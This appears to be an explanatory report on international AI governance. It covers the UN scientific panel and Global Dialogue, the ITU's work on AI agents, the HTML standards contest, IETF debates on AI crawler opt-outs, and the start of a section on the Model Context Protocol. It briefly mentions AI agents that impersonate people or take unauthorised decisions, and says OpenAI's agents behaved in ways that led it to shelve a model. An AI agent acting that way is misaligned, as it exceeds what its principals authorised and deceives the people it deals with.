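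Tech Policy Press published a critique saying that the panel warns about developers assessing their own models, yet bases many of its claims about what models can do on evidence from developers or people close to them. The criticism is fair, although the panel had few alternatives. Outsiders can check some of the claims, such as that Anthropic's model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD. The operating system's code is public, so anyone with the right skills can confirm that the flaw existed. It is much harder to check how often the model searched and found nothing, or what else Anthropic learned and didn't publish.

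According to the same critique, the panel played down its members' disagreements. Its mandate includes recording where scientists disagree, but the report presents a "broad consensus", with the caveat that no member is expected to endorse every point. A government reading it can't tell whether nearly every member accepted a given finding or a third disputed it.

Another objection concerns vocabulary, one of the easier things for an international body to influence. The panel describes AI systems as machines that "perceive, learn and act". Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, argues that this wording leaves out the people who design and train them, and that later policies could inherit the omission. It would be a real problem if a legislature copied the definition into a liability law. But elsewhere, as Salvaggio acknowledges, the panel identified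 design and deployment decisions as the main causes of harm.

The panel works quickly by UN standards. Oweke notes that the UN's climate panel spends six to seven years on each round of assessment, partly because governments review the drafts and approve the summaries. The AI panel finished its first report in three months without government approval, so governments could not weaken the text but have not endorsed it.

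Even a yearly report may be too slow. The panel cited research showing that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. At four months per doubling, that length grows eightfold between annual reports. By November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, from the evaluator METR, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The panel can publish briefs between reports, though Oweke says these get less scientific scrutiny.

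### What came out of Geneva

The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries, over 60 ministers and representatives of more than 1,000 organisations. Brookings described the Dialogue as the first international AI forum where all 193 UN members sat at the same table. The figure of 163 delegations is more specific and probably more reliable, and it is still a very high turnout.

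The panel presented its report, and participants discussed unequal access to AI, human rights, child protection and international cooperation. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reports many calls for action at the close, including one to move from abstract ethics to implementation, but no commitment by any company or government. The formal result was a summary written by the two co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. It records what people said and where their views seemed to converge, and is not a signed agreement.

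The Assembly set up the Dialogue as a place to discuss cooperation and share experience, for at most two days a year, so it would be unfair to call the first meeting a failure. The second meeting has a slightly harder task. Its co-chairs must consult governments and try to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for governing AI. The results will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, at which the Assembly can also decide whether the panel and the Dialogue should continue.

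The second Global Dialogue on AI is due in New York in May 2027. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's next annual report is due in time for it, according to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that new co-chairs were already planning the consultations by November 2026. An agreed text on outside testing of frontier models, for example, would be the first result of this process that governments could hold each other to, at least politically.

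### The ITU's work on AI agents

Two days after the Dialogue, the ITU launched an initiative on AI agents at its own summit in Geneva. *UN's digital agency launches an initiative to make AI agents trustworthy* (Constantin, 2026) describes it as a focus group, which gathers experts before any formal standard exists. The group is meant to develop frameworks that let people recognise an agent, trust it to act within limits, and hold it answerable to whoever it acts for. The ITU is worried about agents that impersonate people or take decisions nobody authorised.

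For example, a piece of software that claims to represent a customer might ask a bank to move £5,000. The bank needs to know whether it is dealing with an agent, whose agent it is, and whether the customer allowed it to move that much. If every developer answered these questions in a different format, the bank would have to build a separate check for each format or refuse all agents.

Focus groups are usually open to people from outside the ITU, but they can't issue standards. A focus group normally passes its reports to a study group, where member states and member organisations can turn them into a draft "Recommendation", the ITU's name for a standard. A purely technical draft can pass after a four-week comment period if nobody raises a serious objection. A draft with consequences for regulation takes longer because the ITU has to consult its member states, and rules on who is answerable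 for an agent could easily fall into this category. Even a finished Recommendation is voluntary unless a country writes it into law.

The ITU has 194 member states and more than 1,000 companies, universities and other organisations as members, according to *Geneva Digital Week unites the world to harness AI for humanity*, by the ITU. The speed of standards development is a bigger worry than the breadth of membership. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for technology, told an ITU session in July 2025 that the typical process for developing standards is "not fit for purpose for what AI needs", according to Digital Watch's *High-level AI Standards panel* (2025). Many AI standards already exist, and the same session launched a shared database of more than 700 standards and technical reports.

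The ITU's work on identifying agents is more likely to reach products than its work on keeping them within limits. Companies gain from a common format for identification because their agents are then accepted in more places, and the UN panel also saw a need for common protocols for agents' communication and payments. Keeping agents within limits is closer to an externality standard, which developers have less reason to adopt. Even where companies want a shared format, an industry group could set one before the ITU's experts finish their reports, much as the internet came to run on the IETF's standards instead of ISO's.

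### The case for including everyone

Supporters of the UN's role argue first that other forums leave many countries out. The panel cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, take no part in the major discussions on governing AI. Guterres said the Dialogue gave "every country a seat at the table", according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). The Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* presents the Dialogue as a response to imbalances of power among governments and between industry and everyone else. It says the choice of El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs is a move away from the usual group of Western countries.

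There is a practical argument for broad membership as well as one about fairness. Countries without a frontier developer still use frontier models, and they run into problems that a test in English would miss. The panel found that models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data. In Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". A developer in San Francisco is unlikely to find that mistake unless a Tigrinya speaker tells it where to look.

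Shared evidence could also make agreement easier. Most governments can't evaluate a frontier model themselves, and a ministry in a small country has little reason to trust an assessment from OpenAI or from the US or Chinese government. The panel gives that ministry a free assessment that both American and Chinese scientists worked on. If the United States and China ever negotiate limits on AI, they will at least have a description of the risks that experts from both countries helped to write.

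Most UN members aren't primarily trying to restrain frontier developers, which weakens this case. Many want cheaper access, more computing power and trained staff. China actively supports this agenda at the UN and asked the panel to make capacity-building a "core issue". Xinhua reported that Song Haitao, one of the panel's Chinese members, told the Dialogue that countries in the Global South lack the capacity to evaluate models, audit their security and set standards (Wang and Chen, 2026, in Chinese). Song also said that China was using the UN to help them.

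These aims can support oversight, since a country with its own evaluators can ask a developer better questions, but they can also conflict with it. A country worried about cyberattacks may see a six-month delay to a risky model as sensible, while a country that hoped to use the model in its hospitals may see the delay as one more exclusion. A forum with 163 delegations has to find wording that both can accept, and such wording tends to require very little of developers.

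### No inspectors, and an absent superpower

Unlike the EU's AI Office, the panel can't demand test results or fine a company that withholds them. If Google or OpenAI ignored the panel, it could only report that the information was missing. When the panel released its preliminary report, Bengio said that science can't currently guarantee that more capable AI won't cause catastrophic harm, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The panel can't find out how close any particular unreleased model comes to causing such harm.

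Member states could give a future body the right to inspect, but the body would need American cooperation to use it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all American, and the US government has shown it can take a model off the market within days. It has also said it won't cede authority over AI to international bodies. A developer that wanted to show UN scientists a model might not be allowed to under the unpublished US framework for frontier models. The United States has a seat at the UN and two scientists on the panel, but its membership doesn't secure the cooperation that inspections would need.

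The panel's independence is also in question. Oweke points out that four of the 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies, even though nearly every government wanted to keep the industry at a distance. Excluding them would have removed some of the few members who might know firsthand how companies build AI. The panel could have asked them not to work on passages about their employers, but the founding resolution doesn't require that.

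In September 2026 a Byline Times investigation reported close ties between the panel and donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed. The UN then acknowledged "conflicts" of interest (Ahmed, 2026, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*). The resolution only partly addresses this problem. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal interests when they are nominated and keep the information up to date, but the UN doesn't have to publish the disclosures. The panel does name its own donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund.

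Ties to a company's funder are a weaker conflict of interest than a salary from the company, and a panel eager to please developers would probably not have written that safety depends on developers' goodwill. But conflicts can also affect what a report leaves out, and readers can't judge that without seeing the panel's disclosures. Publishing them would take little effort and would answer much of the criticism.

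### The appeals of September 2026

Also in September, 21 countries and the European Union issued a statement calling for international oversight of AI. Around the same time, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, addressed the UN Security Council. Unlike the General Assembly, the Council can make decisions that bind every member state. But the United States and China can each veto its resolutions, so binding oversight would need the consent of the United States, which had voted against the scientific panel seven months earlier.

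No government or frontier developer has publicly attributed a later decision to the statement or to Altman's address. OpenAI paused training and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra that month, but its agents' behaviour and its own safety tests explain those decisions better. OpenAI and Anthropic were also calling for outside checks while developing their own private oversight systems, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic Want Outside AI Safety Checks* (2026).

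At the end of the month, the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) observed that governments and companies still disagreed about the risks, the safeguards and who should set them. The countries behind the statement don't have to wait for agreement. The EU can already demand information from developers that sell there, and the other 21 could pass similar laws and share what they learn. They make up only about a ninth of the UN's membership, but a developer that wants their customers would have to give them information, which the panel can't require.

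## How browser makers took over the HTML standard

HTML is the language that browsers such as Chrome and Safari turn into the web pages people see on screen. The W3C, a consortium with hundreds of member organisations, used to publish its own official HTML standard. Since 2019 it has deferred to a group run by four browser makers. ISO had lost a similar contest over standards for the internet itself a generation earlier.

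### ISO's network standards and the internet

In 1977 representatives of the British computer industry proposed an ISO committee to write standards that would let computers from different makers exchange data. The project, Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), won the support of large computer companies and many governments. Russell (2013), in *The Internet That Wasn't*, argues that OSI's openness ruined it. Any interested party could join, and hundreds of engineers argued over details as small as whether to write "will comply" or "should comply". Computer and telephone engineers couldn't agree on how data should cross a network, so they included both designs, which made the standard larger and more complicated.

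A small group of researchers funded by ARPA, the US military's research agency, developed the rival protocols, TCP/IP, which the IETF later maintained. ARPA paid researchers to build TCP/IP into popular operating systems, and in January 1983 it stopped supporting the older protocol on its network, so its contractors had to switch to stay connected. In 1988 the US Department of Commerce ordered federal agencies to buy only OSI-compliant computers after August 1990, but by the mid-1990s the OSI project was over.

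Replying in *OSI* to Russell's article, the internet engineer Chiappa (2013) puts more weight on TCP/IP's head start. A network is more useful when it reaches more people, so each new user gave others more reason to choose TCP/IP. Working code and adoption decided the contest, although the American government paid for much of both.

David Clark, another internet engineer, summed up his colleagues' approach in 1992 as "rough consensus and running code", a phrase that *'Rough consensus and running code' and the Internet-OSI standards war* (2006) explains. But the IETF can't make anyone adopt its standards either. In 1996 internet engineers defined IPv6, a new version of the Internet Protocol, and Russell notes that it carried only about 1% of internet traffic in 2013.

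### The W3C turns down the browser makers

In the early 2000s the W3C planned to replace HTML with XHTML, a stricter language. The browser makers Mozilla and Opera wanted to extend HTML instead, so that new features would work alongside the pages already online. They proposed this at a W3C workshop in San Jose on 1 and 2 June 2004.

About 60 people attended. Ian Hickson of Opera asked for a straw poll on whether the W3C should extend HTML and related technologies for web applications such as online shops and calendars, and lost by 11 votes to 8. A narrower version lost by 14 to 8. According to the W3C's summary (2004), the results weren't binding, but the consortium didn't intend to put any resources into the idea beyond work already under way.

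Hickson wrote afterwards that all the browser makers present had favoured some version of the proposal but were "easily out-numbered by the non-browser members". W3C's *2004WebAppsWorkshop/reactions* collects his comments and those of other participants. But W3C had opened the workshop to non-members, so the polls recorded the opinions of attendees rather than a vote of W3C's members.

On 4 June, two days after the workshop, Hickson announced the Web Hypertext Application Technology Working Group, or WHATWG. The work had already been going on by private email for several months, according to WHATWG's *WHAT open mailing list announcement* (2004), so it began before the vote. The group wrote its specifications for Safari, Mozilla and Opera in particular, and planned to submit the results to a standards organisation later.

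In 2004, most people used Microsoft's Internet Explorer, and Microsoft wasn't part of the group. The founders could decline to build the W3C's new language into their browsers, but they couldn't make their own features work for everyone.

### Two texts for one language

The W3C soon changed course. In October 2006 it announced that it would work with WHATWG on HTML, and in 2009 it closed the group writing XHTML 2 (Pulse 2.0, *W3C And WHATWG Agree To Collaborate On A Single Version Of HTML*, 2019). It also set up a new HTML group, open to non-members, and invited browser makers to join (ERCIM News, *Developers and Browser Vendors to Shape HTML Future*).

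The two organisations divided the work again in 2012. WHATWG kept a "living standard" that its editors could change at any time, while the W3C published numbered versions. The W3C didn't approve HTML5 until October 2014, when people were already using its features, according to The History of the Web's *When Standards Divide*.

This left website developers with two official texts for HTML. If the texts differed on how a form should behave, a developer had to find out which one the browsers followed.

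Microsoft joined the other browser makers in November 2017, when it signed WHATWG's *Steering Group Agreement* (2017) with Apple, Google and Mozilla. The four companies also adopted a patent policy, which made it easier for large firms to take part. In April 2018 all four opposed a new W3C version of the DOM, the standard for how a page's scripts read and change the page. *Browser Vendors Win War With W3C* (2019) quotes ZDNet's account of the dispute.

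### What the W3C agreed to in 2019

The W3C and WHATWG signed an agreement on 28 May 2019 under which WHATWG would be the main developer of HTML and the DOM, and the W3C would drop its plans for HTML 5.3 and DOM 4.1 (W3C, 2019). The W3C can still endorse the snapshots that WHATWG publishes about every six months, and it expected to do so at least once a year. Both organisations aim to approve the same document.

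If W3C participants object to a snapshot, the agreement sets out these steps:

1. The W3C's HTML group takes the objection to WHATWG's editors.
2. If they can't agree, the group takes it to WHATWG's steering group, which consists of the four browser makers.
3. The HTML group looks for a way round the problem, such as a separate extension to HTML. Either side can ask the W3C's technical advisers for a non-binding opinion.
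4. The W3C's Director decides whether the objection is justified. If it is, the W3C can ask the steering group to reconsider, refuse to endorse the snapshot, or endorse it with a companion document.
5. As a last resort, the W3C can publish its own version with differences, and WHATWG can then end the agreement.

The last step would again leave two versions of the HTML standard, and browser makers could ignore the W3C's. Most of the agreement is only a statement of intent, and either side can leave with nine months' notice.

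The W3C transferred six more specifications to WHATWG, including Web IDL, a language that other web standards use to describe their programming interfaces (W3C, 2021). The W3C now directs readers of its site to WHATWG's text, which it says "obsoletes all other previously-published HTML specifications".

### Why a vote can't overrule a browser maker

Suppose the W3C's members voted unanimously to add an HTML element for sheet music. If Chrome and Safari didn't support it, most visitors to a music site wouldn't see any notes, so the site's developers would keep using pictures. But if the browser makers added the element without a vote, developers could start using it straight away.

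A developer complained to Hickson in 2009 that he had given browser makers a veto over HTML. Hickson (2009), in *Chipset support is a good argument*, replied that they had one regardless of what he did: "If implementors don't implement the spec, then the spec is fiction." He thought a browser needed about 1% of users before its maker could really affect the web's direction. A small browser maker's veto is weaker than he suggested, because its users may switch browsers if popular websites stop working.

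WHATWG wrote the browser makers' veto into its rules. According to the text copied in domenic's *Working mode before and after* (2019), a new feature needs the support of at least two implementers, though that support isn't binding. WHATWG's form for proposing a change to HTML is stricter and calls for at least two interested implementers "and none opposed". The form lists three browser engines, the software that turns code into pages: Google's Chromium, Mozilla's Gecko and Apple's WebKit. Microsoft has rebuilt its browser on Chromium, so there are now fewer independent engines than companies on the steering group.

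The steering group has the final say on everything WHATWG does. A company can join only if it develops a major browser engine, distributes its browser widely, and every existing member agrees. In March 2026, WHATWG still listed representatives of the same four companies. The members usually decide without a vote, but if one of them asks for a vote, a proposal needs the support of two-thirds, which in practice means three of the four. A company that loses a vote on a feature can still refuse to build it into its browser.

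Outsiders can report problems with a WHATWG standard, propose text and object in public. WHATWG's *Further working mode changes* explains that anyone can contribute without paying a fee, though contributors must promise free use of any relevant patents they hold. Under WHATWG's *Workstream Policy*, only editors can change a standard, but a participant who disagrees with an editor can appeal to the steering group.

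But the rules favour some arguments over others. WHATWG advises people who think a standard is wrong to show that it doesn't match what browsers do now or will do soon. A privacy group can still object that a feature helps advertisers track people, but it has to persuade companies that may profit from the tracking.

### The vote on encrypted video

The W3C had its largest dispute of this kind over Encrypted Media Extensions (EME), which let a browser play copy-protected video from services such as Netflix by connecting it to separate decryption software. Opponents objected that many countries ban bypassing copy protection, even for harmless reasons. A researcher looking for security flaws could therefore face a lawsuit.

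The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group and W3C member, offered a compromise. It would stop opposing EME if companies promised not to use these laws against people who bypassed the protection, unless the companies also had another legal claim, such as copyright infringement. The W3C's leaders refused, and its Director, Tim Berners-Lee, overruled the members' objections in July 2017. EFF appealed, arguing that the W3C had never put the compromise to its members.

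The appeal led to a vote on Berners-Lee's decision. W3C (2017) reported 108 votes in favour, 57 against and 20 abstentions, from a membership of more than 400. Fewer than half the members took part, and 65% of those who voted for or against supported EME. The W3C published the standard on 18 September, and EFF resigned. In its resignation letter, EFF called the appeal the first against a Director in the W3C's history and accused the largest corporate members of rejecting any meaningful compromise.

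Browser makers were on the winning side of the vote, so it shows how little a large minority could get from them, not that they could defeat a majority. In W3C's *On EME in HTML5*, Berners-Lee argued that browser makers would have developed EME elsewhere if the W3C had refused, because the consortium "does not have any power to forbid anything". Most browsers already supported EME by the time of the vote.

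Berners-Lee was probably right that browsers would have had copy protection even if the W3C had refused to approve EME. But the companies wanted the W3C's approval, its staff's help and its members' patent commitments, and the W3C could have asked for more in return. Berners-Lee thought EME gave the W3C too little leverage to do so, partly because the companies writing the standard weren't the ones most likely to sue researchers. The W3C did add sections on security and privacy, but the standard doesn't specify how far a browser must isolate the decryption software from the rest of a user's computer.

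### Where the W3C's rules did bind companies

The W3C has had much more success with its Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, which explain how to make websites usable by people with disabilities. One rule in version 2.0, published in 2008, requires a contrast ratio of at least 4.5 to 1 between ordinary text and its background, so that people with poor eyesight can read the text.

Governments gave the guidelines legal force. In 2017 the United States wrote version 2.0 into its accessibility rules for federal agencies. The EU requires public bodies to make their websites accessible, and the harmonised standard for that law includes version 2.1.

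Private companies have had to comply too. In 2014 the tax preparation company H&R Block agreed to make its website and apps meet version 2.0 of the W3C's accessibility guidelines, to settle a case that the US Justice Department had joined. Since June 2025 the European Accessibility Act has applied to services including online shops, consumer banking and e-books. It requires websites to be "perceivable, operable, understandable and robust", which are the four principles of the W3C's guidelines.

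The browser makers' veto mattered less for the accessibility guidelines because website owners make many of the required changes themselves. A bank can darken its text without waiting for Google to change Chrome. Many websites still break the guidelines, but a customer or regulator can measure the contrast and complain.

The W3C also influenced how WHATWG, the browser makers' group, operates. In *WHATWG Working Mode Changes*, the W3C said it was "flattered" that WHATWG had adopted many features the two now shared, including a patent policy in line with the W3C's own.

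### How far the comparison with AI goes

Frontier developers have a veto much like the browser makers', since a committee's safety test can't affect a model's release if the developer never runs it. But the browser makers had to agree on one text because HTML is an interoperability standard, whereas OpenAI and Google could reject an international safety standard without agreeing on a replacement. HTML is more like the protocols that connect AI agents to other companies' software. Outsiders can also check a browser by loading a test page, but they usually can't tell whether a developer skipped a test before release. Safety rules are more like the accessibility guidelines, which companies followed because the law required it. To enforce safety rules the same way, a government would need requirements as easy to check as a contrast ratio, and a right to inspect unreleased models.

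## Internet engineers and the rules for AI crawlers

Frontier developers use programs called crawlers to collect text from public websites, and they train their models partly on that text. Since January 2025 the IETF, which maintains many of the internet's core standards, has been trying to agree on a standard way for website owners to tell AI companies how they may use it. The IETF has no formal membership, but if it succeeds, it could affect one of the main inputs to frontier models.

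### What robots.txt can and can't do

Website owners already give crawlers instructions in a file called robots.txt. For example:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
Allow: /press/
```

With these lines, the site's owner asks GPTBot, which collects training data for OpenAI, to crawl only the site's press pages. Both rules match a page such as /press/launch, and the longer, more specific rule applies.

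Websites began using robots.txt in the 1990s, and the IETF published it as a standard, RFC 9309, in 2022. The standard, *Robots Exclusion Protocol*, states that crawlers are "requested to honor" the rules in the file, which "are not a form of access authorization". A crawler that ignores the file can still fetch the pages unless the owner blocks it some other way.

Robots.txt also controls only crawling, not how companies use the content. Google repeated this in October 2026, according to Southern (2026), in *Google's Illyes*. This limit causes trouble when one crawler has several purposes. Googlebot collects pages for both search and AI, so a site that bans it risks disappearing from Google's search results.

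Google offers a label, Google-Extended, which site owners can name in robots.txt as if it were a crawler. It lets them refuse the use of their pages for training Gemini and for "grounding", in which the model draws on web pages to answer a question. But the label doesn't keep a site out of AI Overviews or AI Mode, the AI-written answers in Google Search (Rijo 2026, *Explaining Google-Extended*). Other AI companies have their own labels, so an owner who wants to refuse them all has to maintain a growing list.

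### How the working group decides

The main tasks of the IETF's AI Preferences working group (AIPREF) are to write a vocabulary of uses that a content owner can allow or refuse, and to develop a way to attach those preferences to web content. The charter in IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* rules out work on enforcing preferences, authenticating crawlers or auditing AI training.

Anyone can join the group's mailing list. Attending its April 2026 meeting online required only a free account, according to IETF's *AI Preferences 2026-04 Interim Meeting Arrangements*. The owner of a small blog has taken part alongside Google and the BBC. But the group has also met in Brussels, London, Madrid, Zurich and Toronto, and a company can afford those trips more easily than a blogger can.

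The chairs decide when the group has reached rough consensus, based on whether it has dealt with each objection, not on how many people raised it. An objection can fail if the group has considered and answered it, even if the objector isn't persuaded. A serious objection that the group hasn't answered can hold up a draft that most people like. The chairs use the mailing list to confirm the results of meetings, so that people who couldn't attend can object. When a draft seems finished, they issue a "last call" for remaining objections.

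This makes it harder for a company to win by sending more employees, but it gives the chairs a lot of discretion. It also works best when an objection has a technical answer, but many of AIPREF's disputes are about who should profit from a web page.

### What a preference would look like

Under Illyes and Thomson (2026), in *AI Preference Attachment*, a website could add a line to robots.txt:

```
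User-Agent: *
Allow: /
Content-Usage: train-ai=n, search=y
```

Any crawler may then visit the site, and the crawler's operator may use the pages for search but not for AI training. A server could also send the last line with an individual page, which would let a newspaper set different preferences for its articles and its press releases.

*A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) treats any use that the content owner doesn't mention as "unknown" and leaves companies to choose a default. If two statements conflict, the more restrictive one normally applies. A contract can override these statements, so a publisher could refuse training in general but sell permission to one developer.

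The draft is explicit that a company that receives a preference "has a choice whether to follow" it.

### Where training ends and search begins

The September 2026 version of the vocabulary has three categories. The table applies them to a web page with a recipe.

| What a company does with the recipe | Category |
| --- | --- |
| Adjusts a chatbot's parameters using the text | AI Training |
| Retrieves the page and has a chatbot write an answer from it | AI Use |
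| Shows the title, a short excerpt and a link | Search |
| Trains a model that only ranks links in its search engine | Search |
| Answers a user who pasted the recipe into a chatbot | None |

Search is an exception to the other two categories. If an owner allows search but refuses training, a search engine can still train models on the page, provided it uses them only to find and present links. Search companies had told the group that they train and use AI models to produce ordinary search results, so without this exception, refusing training might have removed a site from search.

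IETF (2026) minutes from March record publishers' concern that sites refusing AI training would drop out of search results. Some participants saw this as an imbalance of power. Publishers also want to stop AI answers that replace visits to their sites. A participant from EDRLab, which develops e-book software, expected nearly all publishers to allow search. The participant wondered why the group spent so much time on search while neglecting the use of pages as input to AI.

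Microsoft's Krishna Madhavan proposed more detailed controls over how much of a page a search engine or chatbot could display. Another proposal focused on AI output that substitutes for the original. According to the IETF's *AIPREF Working Group Interim Meeting* (2026), participants were still arguing in March 2026 about whether the definition of training should include fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further to specialise it.

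Libraries and digital rights groups worried about a broad category in an early draft, "automated processing", which would have let an owner refuse uses that nobody had thought of yet. Lila Bailey of the Internet Archive objected that it could cover screen readers and captioning tools for people with disabilities. *AI Preferences Signaling* (Badii, Bailey and Levy, 2025) sets out how preferences could affect people who read the web rather than publish on it. Supporters of the category replied that owners shouldn't have to predict every new use of their work.

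### Two missed deadlines

The group originally planned to submit both documents for approval in August 2025, only eight months after it started. Its last call on the vocabulary ended on 18 September, and the draft failed because of strong disagreement. Five days later, the IETF moved both deadlines to August 2026.

In November 2025 the group was "back to square one", according to the IETF's *Session Summary* (2025), an unofficial document written by an AI system. Participants couldn't agree on "automated processing", and the chairs expected to remove it. The minutes from March 2026 describe progress at special meetings but little between them.

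The group also did not finish the standard by the end of August 2026. The draft that Keller and Thomson published that month covered only training and search. The September draft brought back a category for AI use, the most contentious of the three, and carried a warning that its contents "DO NOT REFLECT CONSENSUS". It was still the current draft in late November, 22 months after the group began.

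By then participants had nearly settled the definition of training and mostly agreed on search, according to *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (Cooper, 2026). They still disagreed about the use of web pages in AI answers. This may now be the more important question for publishers, because a chatbot can retrieve today's news without having trained on it.

### The signal four companies chose

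On 30 October 2026 Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic announced support for a simpler signal. Its author is an Anthropic engineer, Kelley, in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*. A website owner would write:

```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

The first line gives a purpose where robots.txt normally gives a crawler's name. The group's own draft could express much the same preference, but many existing crawlers could read Kelley's version sooner because it adds no new kind of instruction.

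Microsoft will honour the signal from 1 February 2027 and retire its older opt-out a month later, according to *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026). Google plans to start early in 2027. OpenAI promised support "in the coming months", and Anthropic had begun work but gave no date.

The signal has no formal standing at the IETF, where anyone can submit a draft and people submit more than 1,000 a year. Cooper thinks it may become the de facto standard anyway, because the largest AI and search companies have agreed to read it. These companies have a veto like the one browser makers hold over HTML, and they used their position to act before the group did.

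AIPREF still had some influence on the result. Kelley took the definition of AI training from the group's vocabulary, and OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* credits the group's work. The four companies might have found it harder to agree on one definition without the group's nearly two years of argument. But they had already offered their own opt-outs, so the new signal mainly makes refusal easier. Its effect on training data will depend on how many website owners who hadn't blocked each crawler separately now use the signal.

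The companies also chose the part of the work that burdened them least. The shared signal covers training but not search or AI answers, though Google will also apply it to grounding in Gemini. In July 2026, Google was testing a separate control that keeps a site out of AI search features but leaves it in ordinary results, according to MediaPost's *Google Gives Publishers Opt-Out For AI* (2026).

### Whether crawlers obey

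*Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, a study from May 2025, tested crawlers with three versions of robots.txt. The instructions were to wait 30 seconds between pages in the first version, to visit only certain pages in the second, and, for most bots, to stay away entirely in the third and strictest. On a scale where 1 is full compliance, AI search crawlers scored 0.90 for the delay, 0.67 for the limited pages and 0.35 for the full ban.

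The score for the delay probably overstates how well the crawlers obey it, since a slow crawler can wait 30 seconds without having read the file. The researchers therefore compared how each bot behaved with how it behaved under the ordinary file. The results cover crawlers that fetch pages for AI search, and those that collect training data may behave differently.

Other research is somewhat more favourable to the large developers. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) cites one study that found moderate compliance among AI bots and another that found major AI crawlers generally obey the rules. Some apparent violations come from bots that use a false name, so a visitor recorded as GPTBot ignoring a ban might really be someone else's program. According to Flanagan's *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (2026), another IETF group, Web Bot Auth, is working on cryptographic proof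 of a crawler's identity, which would help sites detect false names.

Compliance with AIPREF's preferences will be much harder to check than compliance with robots.txt. A website's records show which pages a crawler fetched, but not whether the company later trained a model on them. If Google fetches a page for search, the owner can't see whether Google also uses it to train Gemini. The group's charter excludes the auditing that might reveal this.

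### Blocking, licences and lawsuits

Website owners can block AI crawlers without waiting for the IETF. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of the world's websites, can refuse a crawler's requests before they reach a site. In July 2025 it began blocking known AI crawlers by default for new customers. It also tries to catch bots that use false names, and can limit its blocking to pages with advertisements, according to the third-party notes in *Cloudflare's managed robots.txt and ad-aware AI bot blocking*.

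Cloudflare also has its own preference signal. Search Engine World's *Cloudflare Enters the Robots.txt Fray with a “Content Signals Policy”* explains that site owners can write "search=yes,ai-train=no" in robots.txt. According to *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026), Cloudflare said it would add such a line to the files it manages for customers. One company could therefore spread a preference widely while the IETF was still debating what the words meant.

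Blocking works without the AI company's cooperation, but it can't allow a crawler's visit for search while refusing the same visit for AI. A site that needs traffic from Google has to let Googlebot in and then rely on Google to respect the site's wishes about AI. A common standard for stating those wishes would be most useful in this situation.

Large publishers can also sell access. OpenAI has signed licensing deals with News Corp and the Financial Times, among others. Such a contract can specify payment, permitted uses and how a chatbot credits its sources, which is far more than a line in robots.txt can specify. Owners of small sites, such as recipe blogs, are unlikely to be offered one.

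Lawsuits have put more money at stake. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case brought by authors over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The judge had ruled that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use, which in American law allows some copying without permission. The settlement therefore gave developers a strong reason to acquire books lawfully, but much less reason to comply when a website's owner refuses to allow training.

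### Whether the law would give a standard force

EU copyright law lets companies copy lawfully accessible text for data mining unless the copyright holder has reserved that right. For online content, the reservation should be machine-readable. A recognised standard for these reservations would help a publisher show that it had refused, and would make it harder for a developer to claim that its crawler couldn't read the reservation.

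The EU code of practice adds pressure on the companies that signed it, because its copyright chapter commits them to follow robots.txt. Cooper writes that the IETF began this work partly because the code was being drafted. 久遠 (2026) reports in *グーグル、AI学習拒否の共通シグナルをrobots.txtに2027年導入へ IETFで標準化議論* that Google has described the shared signal as consistent with the code. European regulation may therefore have influenced the October announcement as much as the engineers did.

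AIPREF's members disagree about how binding their work would be. At the November 2025 meeting, one participant predicted that the Commission would treat an IETF standard as binding through the code, especially if the standard extended robots.txt. Paul Keller, who co-edits the vocabulary, denied that current EU law refers to the group's work or makes any of it mandatory. Both could be right, because a regulator can use a standard that no law mentions as evidence of what a company should have understood. The possibility of legal force also made agreement harder, because a vague category might later restrict far more than the group intended.

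American courts are a less promising route. A developer that can rely on fair use doesn't need the owner's permission, and a refusal in robots.txt probably wouldn't change that. OpenAI calls its support for the new signal voluntary, and it published an article called *Fair use benefits everyone* on the day it announced that support. Its public promise may still carry some legal weight, because American regulators can act against companies that mislead the public about what they do.

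Either way, someone has to find out what a company trained on, and the EU's AI Office can demand records that website owners never see.

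## Model Context Protocol and the Agentic AI Foundation

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way for AI models to use other companies' software, such as calendars, databases and payment services. Anthropic released it in November 2024, and within about a year OpenAI, Google and Microsoft had adopted it. In December 2025 Anthropic gave it to the new Agentic AI Foundation, which now has more than 300 members.

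### From a question to a tool and back

A chatbot without tools can only give instructions. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* points out that the user has to open the calendar or send the email, and that the model can't check whether the action worked.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot when a colleague, Priya, is free on Tuesday. With the current version of MCP, this happens:

1. The chatbot's app asks the calendar company's server which tools it offers. The server sends a list, which the app can store for later.
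2. The app gives the model the list along with the user's question. The model chooses a tool and fills in the details.
3. The app sends the model's request to the server.
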